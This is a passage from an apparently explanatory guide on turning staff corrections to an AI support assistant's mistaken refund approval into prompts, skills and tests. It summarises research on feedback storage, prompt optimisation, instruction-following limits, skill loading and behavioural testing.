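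The employee's refund edit contains a fact, that staff reply within two working days, as well as a rule of conduct. If that period changes to five days, the shop should update the fact and leave the rule unchanged. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FLARE that separates the two. The team built it at Intel for an assistant that looks up documents before it answers.

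FLARE processes users' comments in batches. First, a model adds missing context from the conversation, so that "Wrong, it is Donald Trump" becomes a full statement about who is president in 2025. The model then writes a factual correction, a general guideline, or both. It also rewrites the user's question in a short, standard form and stores it with the results. Next, GPT-4o merges entries that repeat or contradict one another, and a filter removes comments that nobody could act on. When a new question closely resembles a stored one, FLARE adds the factual corrections to the documents the assistant reads and the guidelines to its instructions.

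In the shop, an employee might comment, "Staff need five days, and don't promise anything before they've looked at it." FLARE would store the five days as a fact and the warning as a guideline. If twelve employees wrote in different words that only staff approve refunds, it would keep one guideline. Contradictory comments are harder to handle. If one employee writes two days and another writes five, GPT-4o has no way to determine which is true. Pelc and colleagues acknowledge that FLARE gives every comment it retrieves the same weight, regardless of the commenter's expertise or the comment's age.

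FLARE was tested on 210 comments that users of an internal Intel assistant left over the course of a year after clicking "dislike". It found the relevant feedback for 76 of 80 reworded versions of the users' questions (95%), but a model judged that the assistant used the feedback in only 61% of its answers. In one case, a user had written that a manufacturer used only models a and b, and that model c belonged to another company. The correction was in the assistant's input, yet the new answer again listed all three. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, and a newer model might do better. Even so, putting a rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

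### Having a model rewrite the prompt

Automatic prompt optimisation adds a test before a new instruction goes live. A critic, which can be a person or a model, reads conversations and describes what went wrong. A rewriter model changes the prompt accordingly. The shop then runs the assistant with the new prompt on stored cases and scores the results.

Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models*, write the update as a formula. Let $p_i$ be the prompt in round $i$, $f_i$ the critic's feedback on it, and $R$ the rewriter. Then

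$$p_{i+1}=R(p_i,f_i).$$

In ordinary training, a computer adds a small number to each weight. Text doesn't allow this, because pasting a complaint into a prompt may make the prompt incoherent, so $R$ has to be a language model. In an extended version, the rewriter also sees all earlier prompts and the feedback on them:

$$p_{i+1}=R(p_i,f_i,p_{i-1},f_{i-1},\dots,p_1,f_1).$$

The longer history should help the rewriter avoid undoing an earlier fix. In each round, the critic reads ten conversations and the rewriter proposes two new prompts. The researchers test both on a validation set, a group of cases set aside for choosing between prompts, and keep the one that scores higher.

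Their critic comments on every turn of a conversation. It predicts how the user will feel next and whether the conversation will succeed, and then suggests an improvement. Lin and colleagues compare this to a formula from reinforcement learning,

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward, $V(s_t)$ is the expected success before the reply, $V(s_{t+1})$ is the expected success after it, and $\gamma$ can be 1 for a conversation that ends. The false approval shows why both parts are useful. It pleases the customer, so the immediate reward might be 0.2. If the expected success falls from 0.7 to 0.1, then $\delta_t=0.2+0.1-0.7=-0.4$, and the reply counts as a mistake even though the customer liked it. The formula is only an analogy here, because the critic writes text and never calculates these numbers.

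In a test where users revealed a database question piece by piece, five models answered an average of 33.3% of the questions correctly with the original prompt. Rewriting the prompt using turn-by-turn feedback raised this to 40.8%, and letting the rewriter also see the history raised it to 47.7%. The models scored 74.3% when users gave the whole question at once, so rewriting the prompt recovered about a third of the accuracy lost. It also raised the success rate of an assistant for hotels, restaurants and trains from 42% to 61.9%. That assistant improved about as much when the researchers reversed up to 40% of the success and failure labels that the critic saw, which is encouraging for a shop whose employees sometimes make wrong corrections. The assistants were small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini, and stronger models may have less to gain.

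*GEPA* (2025) introduced a method of the same name that maintains several prompts at once. It starts with one prompt, has a model explain in words what went wrong, and writes a changed version. It keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats in every respect, together called the Pareto frontier. In the shop, one prompt might be best for refunds and another for exchanges, and GEPA would keep both as starting points for further changes. It can also merge two prompts that descend from the same ancestor. Across six tasks, GEPA scored 6% higher on average than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights, with up to 35 times fewer attempts.

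Later work has made GEPA more efficient and shown where it is unreliable. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) found that, with identical settings, merging raised gpt-4.1-mini's score by 1.14 percentage points but lowered Qwen3-8B's by 2.45. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) tries more revisions side by side and runs 20 full tests instead of GEPA's 30. Between them, its variants scored highest in seven of ten combinations of model and task.

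A high score on the cases used to choose a prompt can also mislead. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) compared GEPA with SkillOpt, a method that accepts or rejects single edits. On mathematics problems, SkillOpt raised the score from 78% to 84% on the cases it used for selection, but by only 0.4 points on new problems. GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on the new problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. Part of that gain came from rules about the answer format, such as writing exact values instead of decimals. Such rules are useful if a program checks the answers, but that part of the gain doesn't mean the model got better at mathematics.

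Optimised prompts also tend to fill up with details of the cases they came from. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a command-line agent grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. Much of the new text was lessons about individual test tasks, with exact file paths and the strings that the grading program checked for. The equivalent in the shop would be an instruction about one customer's order number. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), the prompt for a model that reviews another model's actions also grew, from 358 to 1,599 tokens. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points in one test category and 2.8 in another.

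### Rewriting everything or adding single items

GEPA and the method of Lin and colleagues both give the rewriter the whole prompt, so every change puts all the earlier rules at risk. Suppose the rewriter has a 98% chance of keeping each detail in each rewrite. The loss would be hard to notice after one rewrite, but after 50, only about 36% of the original details would be left.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more sudden loss. An agent collected lessons from its tasks, and a model rewrote the whole collection after each task. At step 60, the collection had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut it to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent had reached with no lessons at all. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. It is a single case, presented to motivate their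 own method, but the same thing could happen whenever a model rewrites the whole collection. They also describe a slower problem, brevity bias, in which optimisation drifts towards short, general instructions. In one earlier study, repeated optimisation kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which leaves out everything specific to the software.

ACE, the alternative from Zhang and colleagues, stores the context as a list of small items. Each item has a number, a short text and two counters for how often it helped or did harm. One model carries out a task, a second extracts lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into new items. An ordinary program then adds these to the list, so no model rewrites the older items. The program also occasionally compares items by meaning and removes duplicates. Zhang and colleagues report average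 gains of 10.6% over other methods on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial tasks, with 86.9% less time spent updating the context.

A list also makes it easier for the shop to remove a rule. If staff see that item 17 has caused more harm than good, they can delete it. After several complete rewrites of the prompt, the refund rule may be spread over three sentences that also deal with exchanges and complaints, so staff can no longer remove it by deleting a line.

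The drawback is a longer prompt, though Zhang and colleagues argue that language models, unlike people, work better with long, detailed contexts and can pick out what is relevant themselves. ACE's successor, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), also lets the procedure for building the context change, and produced contexts of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. It needed 4.8 times fewer attempts than ACE to reach a higher accuracy in training. At the shop's 50,000 calls a day, the shortest of these contexts would add 75 million input tokens daily and the longest 4.3 billion.

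### Writing a guard against the rule's side effects

Much shorter instructions can work about as well. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) improved four small models on programming tasks by adding about 56 tokens to the prompt. GEPA added about 701 tokens in the same tests, and the average difference in accuracy was less than 0.01 points. In the shop, the shorter instructions would add 2.8 million tokens a day, while GEPA's would add 35 million.

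Their method accounts for the errors a change introduces. They ran each model on the same problems twice, once answering directly and once reasoning at length first. A stronger model then examined the cases where reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one and the cases where it did the opposite. It used the first group to write improvement instructions, which tell the model what to do more carefully, and the second to write guard instructions, which warn against the new mistakes. It then combined the instructions into three candidate prompts, and the researchers chose the one that did best on validation cases. If two candidates tied, they preferred the one that spoiled fewer answers the model had previously got right.

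The shop could test its refund rule the same way, by running the assistant on stored conversations with and without the rule. Improved conversations would support the instruction "Pass refund requests to staff." If the rule also makes the assistant pass on questions about how long a refund takes, the shop could add the guard "Answer general questions about refunds yourself."

When the models answered directly, the prompts raised accuracy in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, by 3.5 points on average. Faisal and colleagues then left out one kind of instruction at a time. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the full prompt.

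| Task | Without improvement instructions | Without guard instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which error a program raises | −3.18 | −1.41 |
| Writing programs | −2.78 | −1.54 |
| Finding an input that gives a certain output | −4.53 | +3.59 |

The guards helped in two tasks and did considerable harm in the third, so the shop has to test a guard like any other instruction. The benefit of a prompt also depended on the model: one made from a model's own mistakes raised its accuracy by 3.5 points on average, while one made from another model's mistakes raised it by 1.3. Anthropic's guide says that prompts usually still work after a change of model version, but they may lose much of their benefit, at least if the new model differs from the old one as much as these four differed from each other.

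### What happens as rules accumulate

If the shop adds two rules a week, it has about a hundred after a year, and each new one competes with the rest. The best-known early measurement of this effect is IFScale, a 2025 benchmark in which a model writes a business report while following 10 to 500 instructions to include particular words. According to *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), the best of 20 models followed only 68% of the instructions when given 500. Reasoning models such as o3 were almost perfect up to a certain number of instructions and then declined quickly. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early on.

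*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with one to twelve requirements for a short text. One prompt asked for an essay without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs, using certain words. A program checked every requirement. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven requirements it met all of them less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six requirements, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer.

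Failures were nearly independent of one another, which explains the steep decline. If a reply has to satisfy $k$ rules and the model follows rule $j$ with probability $q_j$, then

$$P(\text{all rules followed})\approx q_1\times q_2\times\dots\times q_k.$$

Even if the assistant follows each rule in 99% of replies, it follows ten rules at once in 90%, fifty in 61% and a hundred in 37%. Extra rules also lower the individual probabilities. Averaged over all models, the chance of meeting a single requirement was about

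$$q(k)=0.72\times0.922^{\,k-1},$$

or 41% with eight requirements. All eight held in 5.7% of texts. Multiplying 41% by itself eight times would give less than 0.1%, and the gap probably arises because the average mixes strong models with weak ones.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, up to 160 rules, such as word counts, forbidden words and exact opening phrases. At 80 rules, none of the models produced a single reply that followed them all, whether the rules were in a list, a table or running prose.

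These results overstate the problem for the shop, because every rule in the tests by Vasileva and Eliav applied to every reply, while most of the shop's hundred rules have nothing to do with a given customer. If four of them apply and the assistant follows each 99% of the time, it follows all four in 96% of replies. Kutomanov's experiment supports this distinction. He gave GPT-4o mini rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 rules with 95% accuracy, but only about 18 when every word in the text called for a replacement. Avoiding the letter "e" is also harder than not approving a refund. The limits are also changing quickly, since GPT-5.2 already fell below half at two requirements in Vasileva's test.

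Models still often fail to follow more realistic prompts. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from real agent applications, averaging 1,723 words and about 12 requirements each. The best model at the time fully followed fewer than 30% of them.

Contradictions grow faster than the number of rules, because every new rule can conflict with every old one. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If one pair in a thousand is incompatible, the shop should expect about five contradictions among its hundred rules. For example, the shop might have inferred "Always give a time limit" from the refund edit and "Never promise a date" from another employee's correction.

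This growth can be steep. Vasileva combined requirements at random and discarded sets that no text could satisfy, which removed about 32% of the sets of four and 98% of the sets of twelve. That is roughly what you would expect if 6% of all pairs were incompatible. Her finding that failures are nearly independent therefore applies to rules that don't contradict each other. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found that tension between instructions was an important reason why models followed fewer of them as the number grew. The shop could run their tool, which scores the conflict in a prompt, before it adds a rule.

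The evidence on order is mixed. In IFScale, models given 150 to 200 instructions broke late ones noticeably more often than early ones, but position hardly mattered with few instructions or very many. Vasileva found almost no effect of position among up to twelve requirements. Other studies that Kutomanov reviews found that GPT-4 favoured the early items in a list and Llama 3 8B the late ones. Eliav moved the whole block of rules from the system prompt to the user's message, which helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth. The shop therefore can't rely on general advice to put the refund rule first or last, and has to try both with its own model.

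The wording of the rule may matter too. In Mittal's 2026 experiments, which Kutomanov also summarises, models had to follow rules about the form of an answer while working on a difficult task. They kept following prohibitions, but compliance with rules about the end of the answer fell by up to 50%. So models will probably follow "Never tell a customer that a refund is approved" more reliably than "End every reply with a deadline."

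Checking the reply afterwards helps a little. Elder and colleagues had a model correct its own answers, which raised the share of instructions it followed by up to 7 points with two instructions and up to 4 points with ten. In Vasileva's tests, self-correction and choosing the best of five attempts each let models handle one or two more requirements, while planning the text first made no difference. The shop will gain more by merging duplicate rules, removing contradictions and keeping rules out of conversations that don't need them, for example by moving them into skills.

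## Loading an instruction only when it applies

As the shop adds rules, it can move some from the system prompt into skills, provided the model opens the right file at the right time.

### What the model sees, and when

A skill is a folder that contains a file called SKILL.md and any other files the task requires. In its documentation as of December 2025, Anthropic describes three stages of loading. At the start, the product copies the name and description of every skill into the system prompt, which takes about 100 tokens per skill. If a request matches a description, the model opens SKILL.md with an ordinary file-reading command, and the text, normally under 5,000 tokens, becomes part of its input. If that text refers to other files, the model opens the ones it needs. A skill can also include a program, for example one that calculates a deadline. The model runs the program and receives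 only the result, so the code uses no tokens.

For the refund correction, the shop could write this SKILL.md:

```
---
name: refund-requests
description: How to answer a customer who asks for money back.
  Use when a customer requests a refund or asks whether staff
  have approved one. NOT for general questions about how
  refunds work or how long they take.
---
Only staff can approve refunds.
```

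1. Check the order for a staff decision.
2. If staff have decided, tell the customer what they decided.
3. If they have not, pass the request to staff and tell the
   customer that you have done so.
4. Read reply-times.md and say when staff will answer. Do not
   promise that they will approve the refund.

Does not apply: If the customer only wants to know how long a
refund takes, answer the question yourself.
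```

The exception appears in both the description and the body because the model sees only the description when it decides whether to open the file. An exception in the body alone can't stop the model from opening the file when it shouldn't, though it can limit the damage afterwards. The reply time is in a separate file, reply-times.md, to keep that fact apart from the rule.

A skill doesn't always save tokens. The shop's original one-sentence refund rule is about 16 tokens long, so it uses 800,000 tokens a day over 50,000 calls. A 100-token skill description would use 5 million a day even if the model never opened the file. If the skill loads in 464 of the 10,000 daily conversations and stays in the input for all five calls, it uses fewer tokens than putting the same text in the system prompt only if the file exceeds about 105 tokens. The refund file above is roughly that long, so on its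 own it saves little. A 1,000-token procedure would use 50 million tokens a day in the system prompt and 7.3 million as a skill. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* puts a description at about 50 tokens, which would halve the threshold. Either way, the shop should put related rules into one file instead of giving each rule its own skill.

### An earlier form of conditional correction

Researchers attached conditions to corrections before skills existed. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) corrected a model with sentences of the form "if $c$, then $q$". One patch was "If food is described as bomb, then food is good." It should apply to a review that calls the tacos the bomb, but not to one in which the police find a bomb in the restaurant.

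Their system separates the decision to apply a patch from its effect. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives to a label, such as "positive", for the input $x$. A trained gate estimates the probability $g(x,c)$ that the condition holds. A second component, the interpreter, gives the label a new probability $I(x,q)$ using the hint in the patch. The result is

$$\text{Fix}(x)=g(x,c)\,I(x,q)+\bigl(1-g(x,c)\bigr)f(x).$$

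Suppose the original model gives the taco review a 30% chance of being positive, and the interpreter gives it 95%. If the gate gives a 90% probability that the patch applies, the combined prediction is $0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.3$, or 88.5%. For the police report, a gate value near zero leaves the original prediction almost unchanged. A skill doesn't mix predictions this way, because the model either opens the file or doesn't.

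One test used restaurant reviews that praised the food and criticised the service, or the reverse, with patches specifying which of the two should determine the label. When a patch applied, the model gave the intended label in 79.6% of cases, up from 53.5% without patches. When the patch didn't apply, 99.4% of predictions stayed the same. In a separate test, Murty and colleagues simply put the text of a patch in front of inputs it didn't concern, and more than a third of the predictions changed. Their model, T5-large, was small, and current models are probably better at ignoring irrelevant text. But the shop has the same problem when its refund rule sends a harmless question to staff.

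In two of three tests comparing patches with fine-tuning, fine-tuning needed more than 100 labelled examples to do as well as one to seven patches. In the third test, on slang, 16 examples were enough, but with more training the model increasingly misread the same words when they were used in their ordinary sense.

The gate was the weak point. To help the model recognise married couples, the researchers wrote seven patches, such as "If $p_1$ is the daughter of $p_2$, then label is negative." Used alone, six of the seven made the model worse than the original because the gate applied them to the wrong sentences. Used together, they raised the F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false detections, from 65.5 to 72.9. The gate could often choose the best fit from several patches, even though it was bad at detecting whether a single patch applied. Similarly, adding a skill for exchanges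 might keep the model from opening the refund skill for an exchange, although a model can open both.

### What trigger errors cost

Suppose the refund skill loads in 90% of the 300 daily refund conversations and in 2% of the other 9,700.

| Conversations | Skill loads | Skill doesn't load |
|---|---|---|
| 300 about refunds | 270 | 30 |
| 9,700 about other matters | 194 | 9,506 |

The skill loads 464 times, but only 270 of those loadings (58%) are correct. The share is low because other conversations are far more common than refund conversations. Even if the skill loaded for all 300 refund requests, only 61% of loadings would be correct. If it loaded wrongly in 0.3% of the other conversations instead of 2%, the share would rise to 90%.

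But missed loadings and wrong loadings don't do equal harm. If the assistant wrongly approves refunds in two thirds of the conversations where it hasn't read the rule, the 30 missed loadings a day lead to 20 wrong approvals. A wrong loading often has no effect, because the file contains an exception and a customer's question about a lost parcel gives the assistant no reason to follow the refund steps. If one wrong loading in ten sends a customer to staff needlessly, that happens about 19 times a day.

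The shop could therefore widen the description. If the skill then loaded in 98% of refund conversations and 5% of the others, false approvals would fall from 20 a day to 4, but only 38% of loadings would be in refund conversations, and needless handovers would rise from 19 a day to about 49. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a false approval harms the shop compared with a customer's wait, so the shop has to estimate both before rewriting the description.

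The model may also load a rule and not follow it. If a skill loads in 90% of refund conversations and the assistant follows its rule in 95% of those, the skill works in 85.5% of refund conversations. The same rule in the system prompt would work in 95%, if the other rules there didn't interfere. When breaking a short rule would be expensive, the shop can keep the prohibition in the system prompt and put only the steps in a skill.

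As the shop writes more skills, more conversations will load an irrelevant one. If 20 skills each load wrongly in 2% of conversations, independently of one another, about a third of conversations would load at least one irrelevant file.

### Choosing among similar skills

These rates are assumptions, and most evidence on real ones comes from agents that work with files and programs. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that needed particular skills. In one condition, the agents had only the right skills. In another, they also had two unrelated skills and three that looked suitable but weren't.

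They scored the agent's choice with

$$s=\frac{2\times\text{right skills chosen}}{\text{skills chosen}+\text{right skills available}}.$$

An assistant that opened both the refund and exchange skills when only the refund skill applied would score $2/(2+1)$, or 67%. The table gives this score and the share of tasks the agents completed, both as percentages.

| Model | Completed, no skills | Completed, right skills only | Completed, five wrong skills added | Choice, right skills only | Choice, five wrong skills added |
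|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18 | 88 | 80 | 100 | 90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 | 80 | 76 | 100 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 72 | 70 | 98 | 78 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 66 | 54 | 92 | 86 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 18 | 14 | 92 | 44 |

Zhu and colleagues kept only tasks on which skills had already made a large difference, so the large gains from having the right skills are not typical. The drop after they added the wrong skills is more informative. The small Qwen model made much worse choices, and even Opus 4.7's task completion rate fell by 8 points, although the right skills were still available.

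They then increased the number of wrong skills up to 50,000 and asked the models only to choose a skill, not carry out the task. The score, on a scale from 0 to 1, had fallen by at least 0.10 with about 27 wrong skills for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 46 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 56 for GPT-5.5 and 195 for Opus 4.7. Wrong skills did much more harm when they closely resembled the right one. With 50 of these, GPT-5.5 scored 0.59, compared with 0.84 when the 50 were unrelated to the task. The shop is unlikely to have thousands of skills, but it could easily have separate ones for refund requests, late refunds and exchanges. Merging such skills, or stating in each description when to use another one instead, would probably help more than deleting a few unrelated ones.

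Most models did well at choosing no skill when none applied, even if related skills were available. This suggests that the shop's model may rarely load a skill by mistake in conversations that need none, and may more often load the wrong one when two skills overlap.

An agent can open the wrong skills and still complete its task. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100 and recorded which ones the agents opened. The share of opened skills that were right for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, averaged over two agents, while the share of completed tasks went from 36.4% to 39.3%. The agents opened many files, often including the right one, and related skills may have helped too. The tests checked only the finished work, so agents weren't penalized for reading irrelevant skills. Irrelevant instructions are riskier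 for a support assistant because they can change its next reply to the customer.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents' performance dropped substantially across three conditions. Agents were first told to load the right skills, then left to decide for themselves, and then given distracting skills as well. The right skills were present in all three conditions.

### When a skill improves the work

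Once the model has loaded a skill, the content still has to help. The main benchmark for this is *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has 87 tasks in eight fields, each with skills written by people and a program that checks the result. The researchers ran every task three times with the skills and three times without, on 18 combinations of a model and a harness, which is the program that runs the model and gives it tools. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points. It was 12.6 points in office work, which is probably closer to the shop's situation.

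In this benchmark, agents usually opened the skills, and many of the remaining failures came afterward. Each task offered only skills meant for it, so this is consistent with the results on similar skills. Skills with at most three modules did better than larger collections, which is a reason not to turn the refund skill into a complete customer service manual.

Li and colleagues also let three agents write their own skills with Anthropic's skill-creator before starting a task.

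| Agent | With human-written skills | With its own skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The agents did worse with their own skills than with none. In some runs they never found the skills they had written, in others writing the skills took effort away from the task, and some of the files stated errors as fact. For an earlier edition of the benchmark, *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of only 1.3 points. The editions are hard to compare because, according to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), only 79 of the current 87 tasks appeared in one earlier set of 86. *SoK* also reports that skills lowered performance on 16 of 84 tasks. The largest drop was 39.3 points, on a task where the model already did well and the skill gave conflicting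 guidance.

The same skill can also help one model and hinder another. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran all 87 tasks on each of the nine combinations of three models and three harnesses. Skills raised average success in every combination, by 4.6 to 19.5 points, but on 32 tasks the same skills helped in some combinations and hurt in others. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, because each condition had only three runs.

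An exam timetabling task shows how a reversal can happen. Its skills favoured a method called integer programming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running in the Codex harness, succeeded in all three attempts without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time with the same skills and harness. In one attempt, its integer programming run was cut off, and the model switched to a simpler method that the task allowed. A team that changes its model should therefore recheck its skills, even those that worked well before.

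Cheng and colleagues told the agents to use the skills, so their results don't include trigger errors. But they show that a skill can match the topic and still be of little use. For 23 tasks, they had a model rank published skills by relevance and tested the top five. In 16 of 69 combinations of task and agent, the top-ranked skill did worse than at least one of the others. For a task on cleaning laboratory data, the top-ranked skill converted medical units but needed the original unit, which the agent first had to work out. Likewise, a refund skill with plenty of advice on tone would be relevant but useless if it didn't explain how to pass a request to staff.

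The researchers then ranked the same skills by how many of the task's required steps each one supported. The success rate of the first choice rose by 4.35 percentage points for two agents and 5.80 for the third. Each agent's rate comes from only 69 runs, so these gains amount to three or four more successes per agent. They devised the method after seeing results on these same tasks, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

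Cheng and colleagues derived 17 practices for writing skills from their comparisons. Several would improve the refund skill, including stating where a skill doesn't apply, marking which values in an example need replacing, and explaining what to do if a step fails. If the shop included the employee's edited reply as an example, it would mark "two working days" as a value to look up. It would also add a step for a failed handover, such as "If you cannot pass on the request, tell the customer so." Cheng and colleagues have not tested the practices one at a time, so it isn't known which matter most.

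### Writing a skill from failures and successes

The agents in *SkillsBench* wrote their skills before trying the task, so they had no mistakes to learn from. The shop starts with a mistake and an employee's repair. Jiang and colleagues studied a situation closer to the shop's. They collected successful and failed runs, had a model condense five at a time into a skill, and varied how many of the five were successes. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on SkillsBench and on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

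| Runs used to write the skill | SkillsBench, Codex | SkillsBench, Gemini CLI | Terminal-Bench 2, Codex | Terminal-Bench 2, Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 50.8 | 47.6 | 59.4 | 50.0 |
| 5 successes | 72.5 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 79.2 |
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 62.5 | 66.7 | 78.1 | 74.6 |
| 1 success, 4 failures | 61.7 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 69.2 |
| 5 failures | 45.0 | 41.0 | 51.6 | 47.7 |

Both agents did worse with skills made only from failed runs than with no skill, and the same happened on a third benchmark. A failed run shows what went wrong but may not include anything that works. The shop may gain less from skills made from successful runs than the researchers' agents did, because the researchers apparently tested the skills on the same tasks that produced those runs.

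Labelling the runs as successes or failures also helped. With skills made from three successes and two failures, Gemini completed 74.6% of the Terminal-Bench 2 tasks when the researchers told the model writing the skills which runs had succeeded, and 40.0% when they didn't. A corrected example supplies both a labelled failure and a labelled success, while a thumbs-down supplies only a failure. If the shop has a model write skills, it should give the model corrected examples, along with conversations that staff have checked and approved.

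To find out why skills helped, Jiang and colleagues had a model classify 528 runs with skills and compare them with runs of the same tasks without skills. In 65.7% of the runs, the skill mainly gave the agent a procedure to follow, such as an order of steps or a final check. It supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5%. Failures caused by a badly set-up computer fell from 5.3% to 0.2%, while errors in the algorithm barely changed, from 8.3% to 7.4%. The agent misapplied or ignored the skill in 10.0% of the runs. Passing refunds to staff is a procedure, and skills helped most with procedures in this study. A list of steps may help less with deciding whether an unusual complaint counts as a refund request, which takes more judgement.

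### Deciding whether to edit the skill

Suppose the assistant approves another refund after the shop has added the skill. Adding a sterner sentence to the file is tempting, but the file may not be at fault. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, present a system that collects conversations from many users and has a model revise the skills they share. Before it edits anything, the model has to consider whether the skill, the agent or the environment caused the failure. In the shop, this could lead to the following decisions:

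| What happened | Cause | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant opened the skill, but the file had no step for partial refunds | Skill | Add the step |
| The assistant opened the skill for a lost parcel | Description | Rewrite only the description |
| The file contained the right rule, but the assistant ignored it | Agent | None |
| The order system repeatedly timed out | Environment | At most a short note |

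Leaving the file alone after an agent error keeps the file from growing with every mistake. But the boundary between skill errors and agent errors is less clear than in the table. The assistant may ignore a rule once by chance, but if it ignores the same rule in 30 conversations, the wording may be too vague, and the shop should try a clearer version. The method relies only on a prompt instruction to separate the two kinds of error, and Ma and colleagues did not measure how often the model finds the right cause.

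SkillClaw groups conversations by the skill the agent used and examines successes and failures together. The successes show which parts of the skill file should stay. Conversations in which the agent never opened a skill go into a separate group, where the model looks for procedures that no skill covers yet. If the agent failed to open the refund skill for a refund request, that conversation would end up there, and the model might write a second refund skill when the existing one only needed a better description. The shop can avoid this by comparing every conversation in that group with the existing skill descriptions.

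At night, the system runs the old and new versions of a skill on tasks from that day and keeps the new version only if a model judges its results better. Ma and colleagues simulated six days with eight users and used Qwen3-Max for all the work, including the judging.

| Type of task | Day 1 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 34.6% |
| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% |
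| Safety | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Part of this improvement didn't come from better skills. The search score rose from 30.0% to 34.6% after a night when the system had no new version to try and only retested the existing skills. The whole rise in the safety score, from 24% to 32%, also followed such a night, and the changes accepted on the three nights before hadn't affected it. The system kept the higher score each time, so chance variation between tests could raise the reported score but not lower it. The gains in social interaction and creative work, and the first gain in search, did follow the adoption of a new or rewritten skill.

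## Testing a fix across scenarios

After the shop adds its refund rule, the assistant may answer the original customer correctly but wrongly approve the next refund because that customer worded the request differently. The rule may also make previously correct replies wrong. SkillClaw's nightly retests showed that a score can rise even when nobody has changed anything. The shop therefore needs to test situations related to the original mistake, and run each test enough times to tell a real change from chance.

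### From one correction to five groups of tests

The corrected example supplies the first test. The shop can write the others by changing the customer's wording, the circumstances or the topic.

| Group | Situation | The reply passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | The stored input from the corrected example | doesn't claim that the refund is approved |
| Original case | The same input | passes the request to staff |
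| Rewording | "Can I have my money back for this order?" | passes the request to staff and claims no approval |
| Rewording | "kettles useless, want my 40 euros back" | passes the request to staff and claims no approval |
| Other case within scope | A customer wants half the price back because the box arrived dented | passes the request to staff and claims no approval |
| Other case within scope | A customer writes that an employee promised a refund by phone, but the order shows no decision | passes the request to staff and claims no approval |
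| Similar case outside scope | "How long does a refund take?" | answers without involving staff |
| Similar case outside scope | "Has my refund gone through?", when staff approved it yesterday | reports the approval |
| Unrelated ability | "Do you ship to Norway?" | answers yes |
| Unrelated ability | A customer asks in German where a parcel is | gives the right status in German |

An assistant that sent every message to staff would pass the first six tests and fail the last four. To write the tests, the shop also has to decide what the correction covers. An exchange request belongs in the third group if only staff may approve exchanges and in the fourth if the assistant may approve them, so someone has to ask the employee which rule applies.

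Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this kind of test from software engineering to language models with a method called CheckList. Behavioural tests look only at inputs and outputs, so they work on any model. The tester lists the abilities a task needs, such as understanding negation, and tests each one in up to three ways:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known answers, like the question about Norway.
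- An invariance test changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the result. The shop's rewordings are an example.
- A directional test changes the input in a way that should affect the result. If the shop adds a staff approval to the order, the assistant should stop passing the request on and report the approval.

Templates generate many test inputs by combining a few phrases. The shop can write 15 short phrases (five ways of asking for money back, six products and four reasons) and combine them into 120 refund requests.

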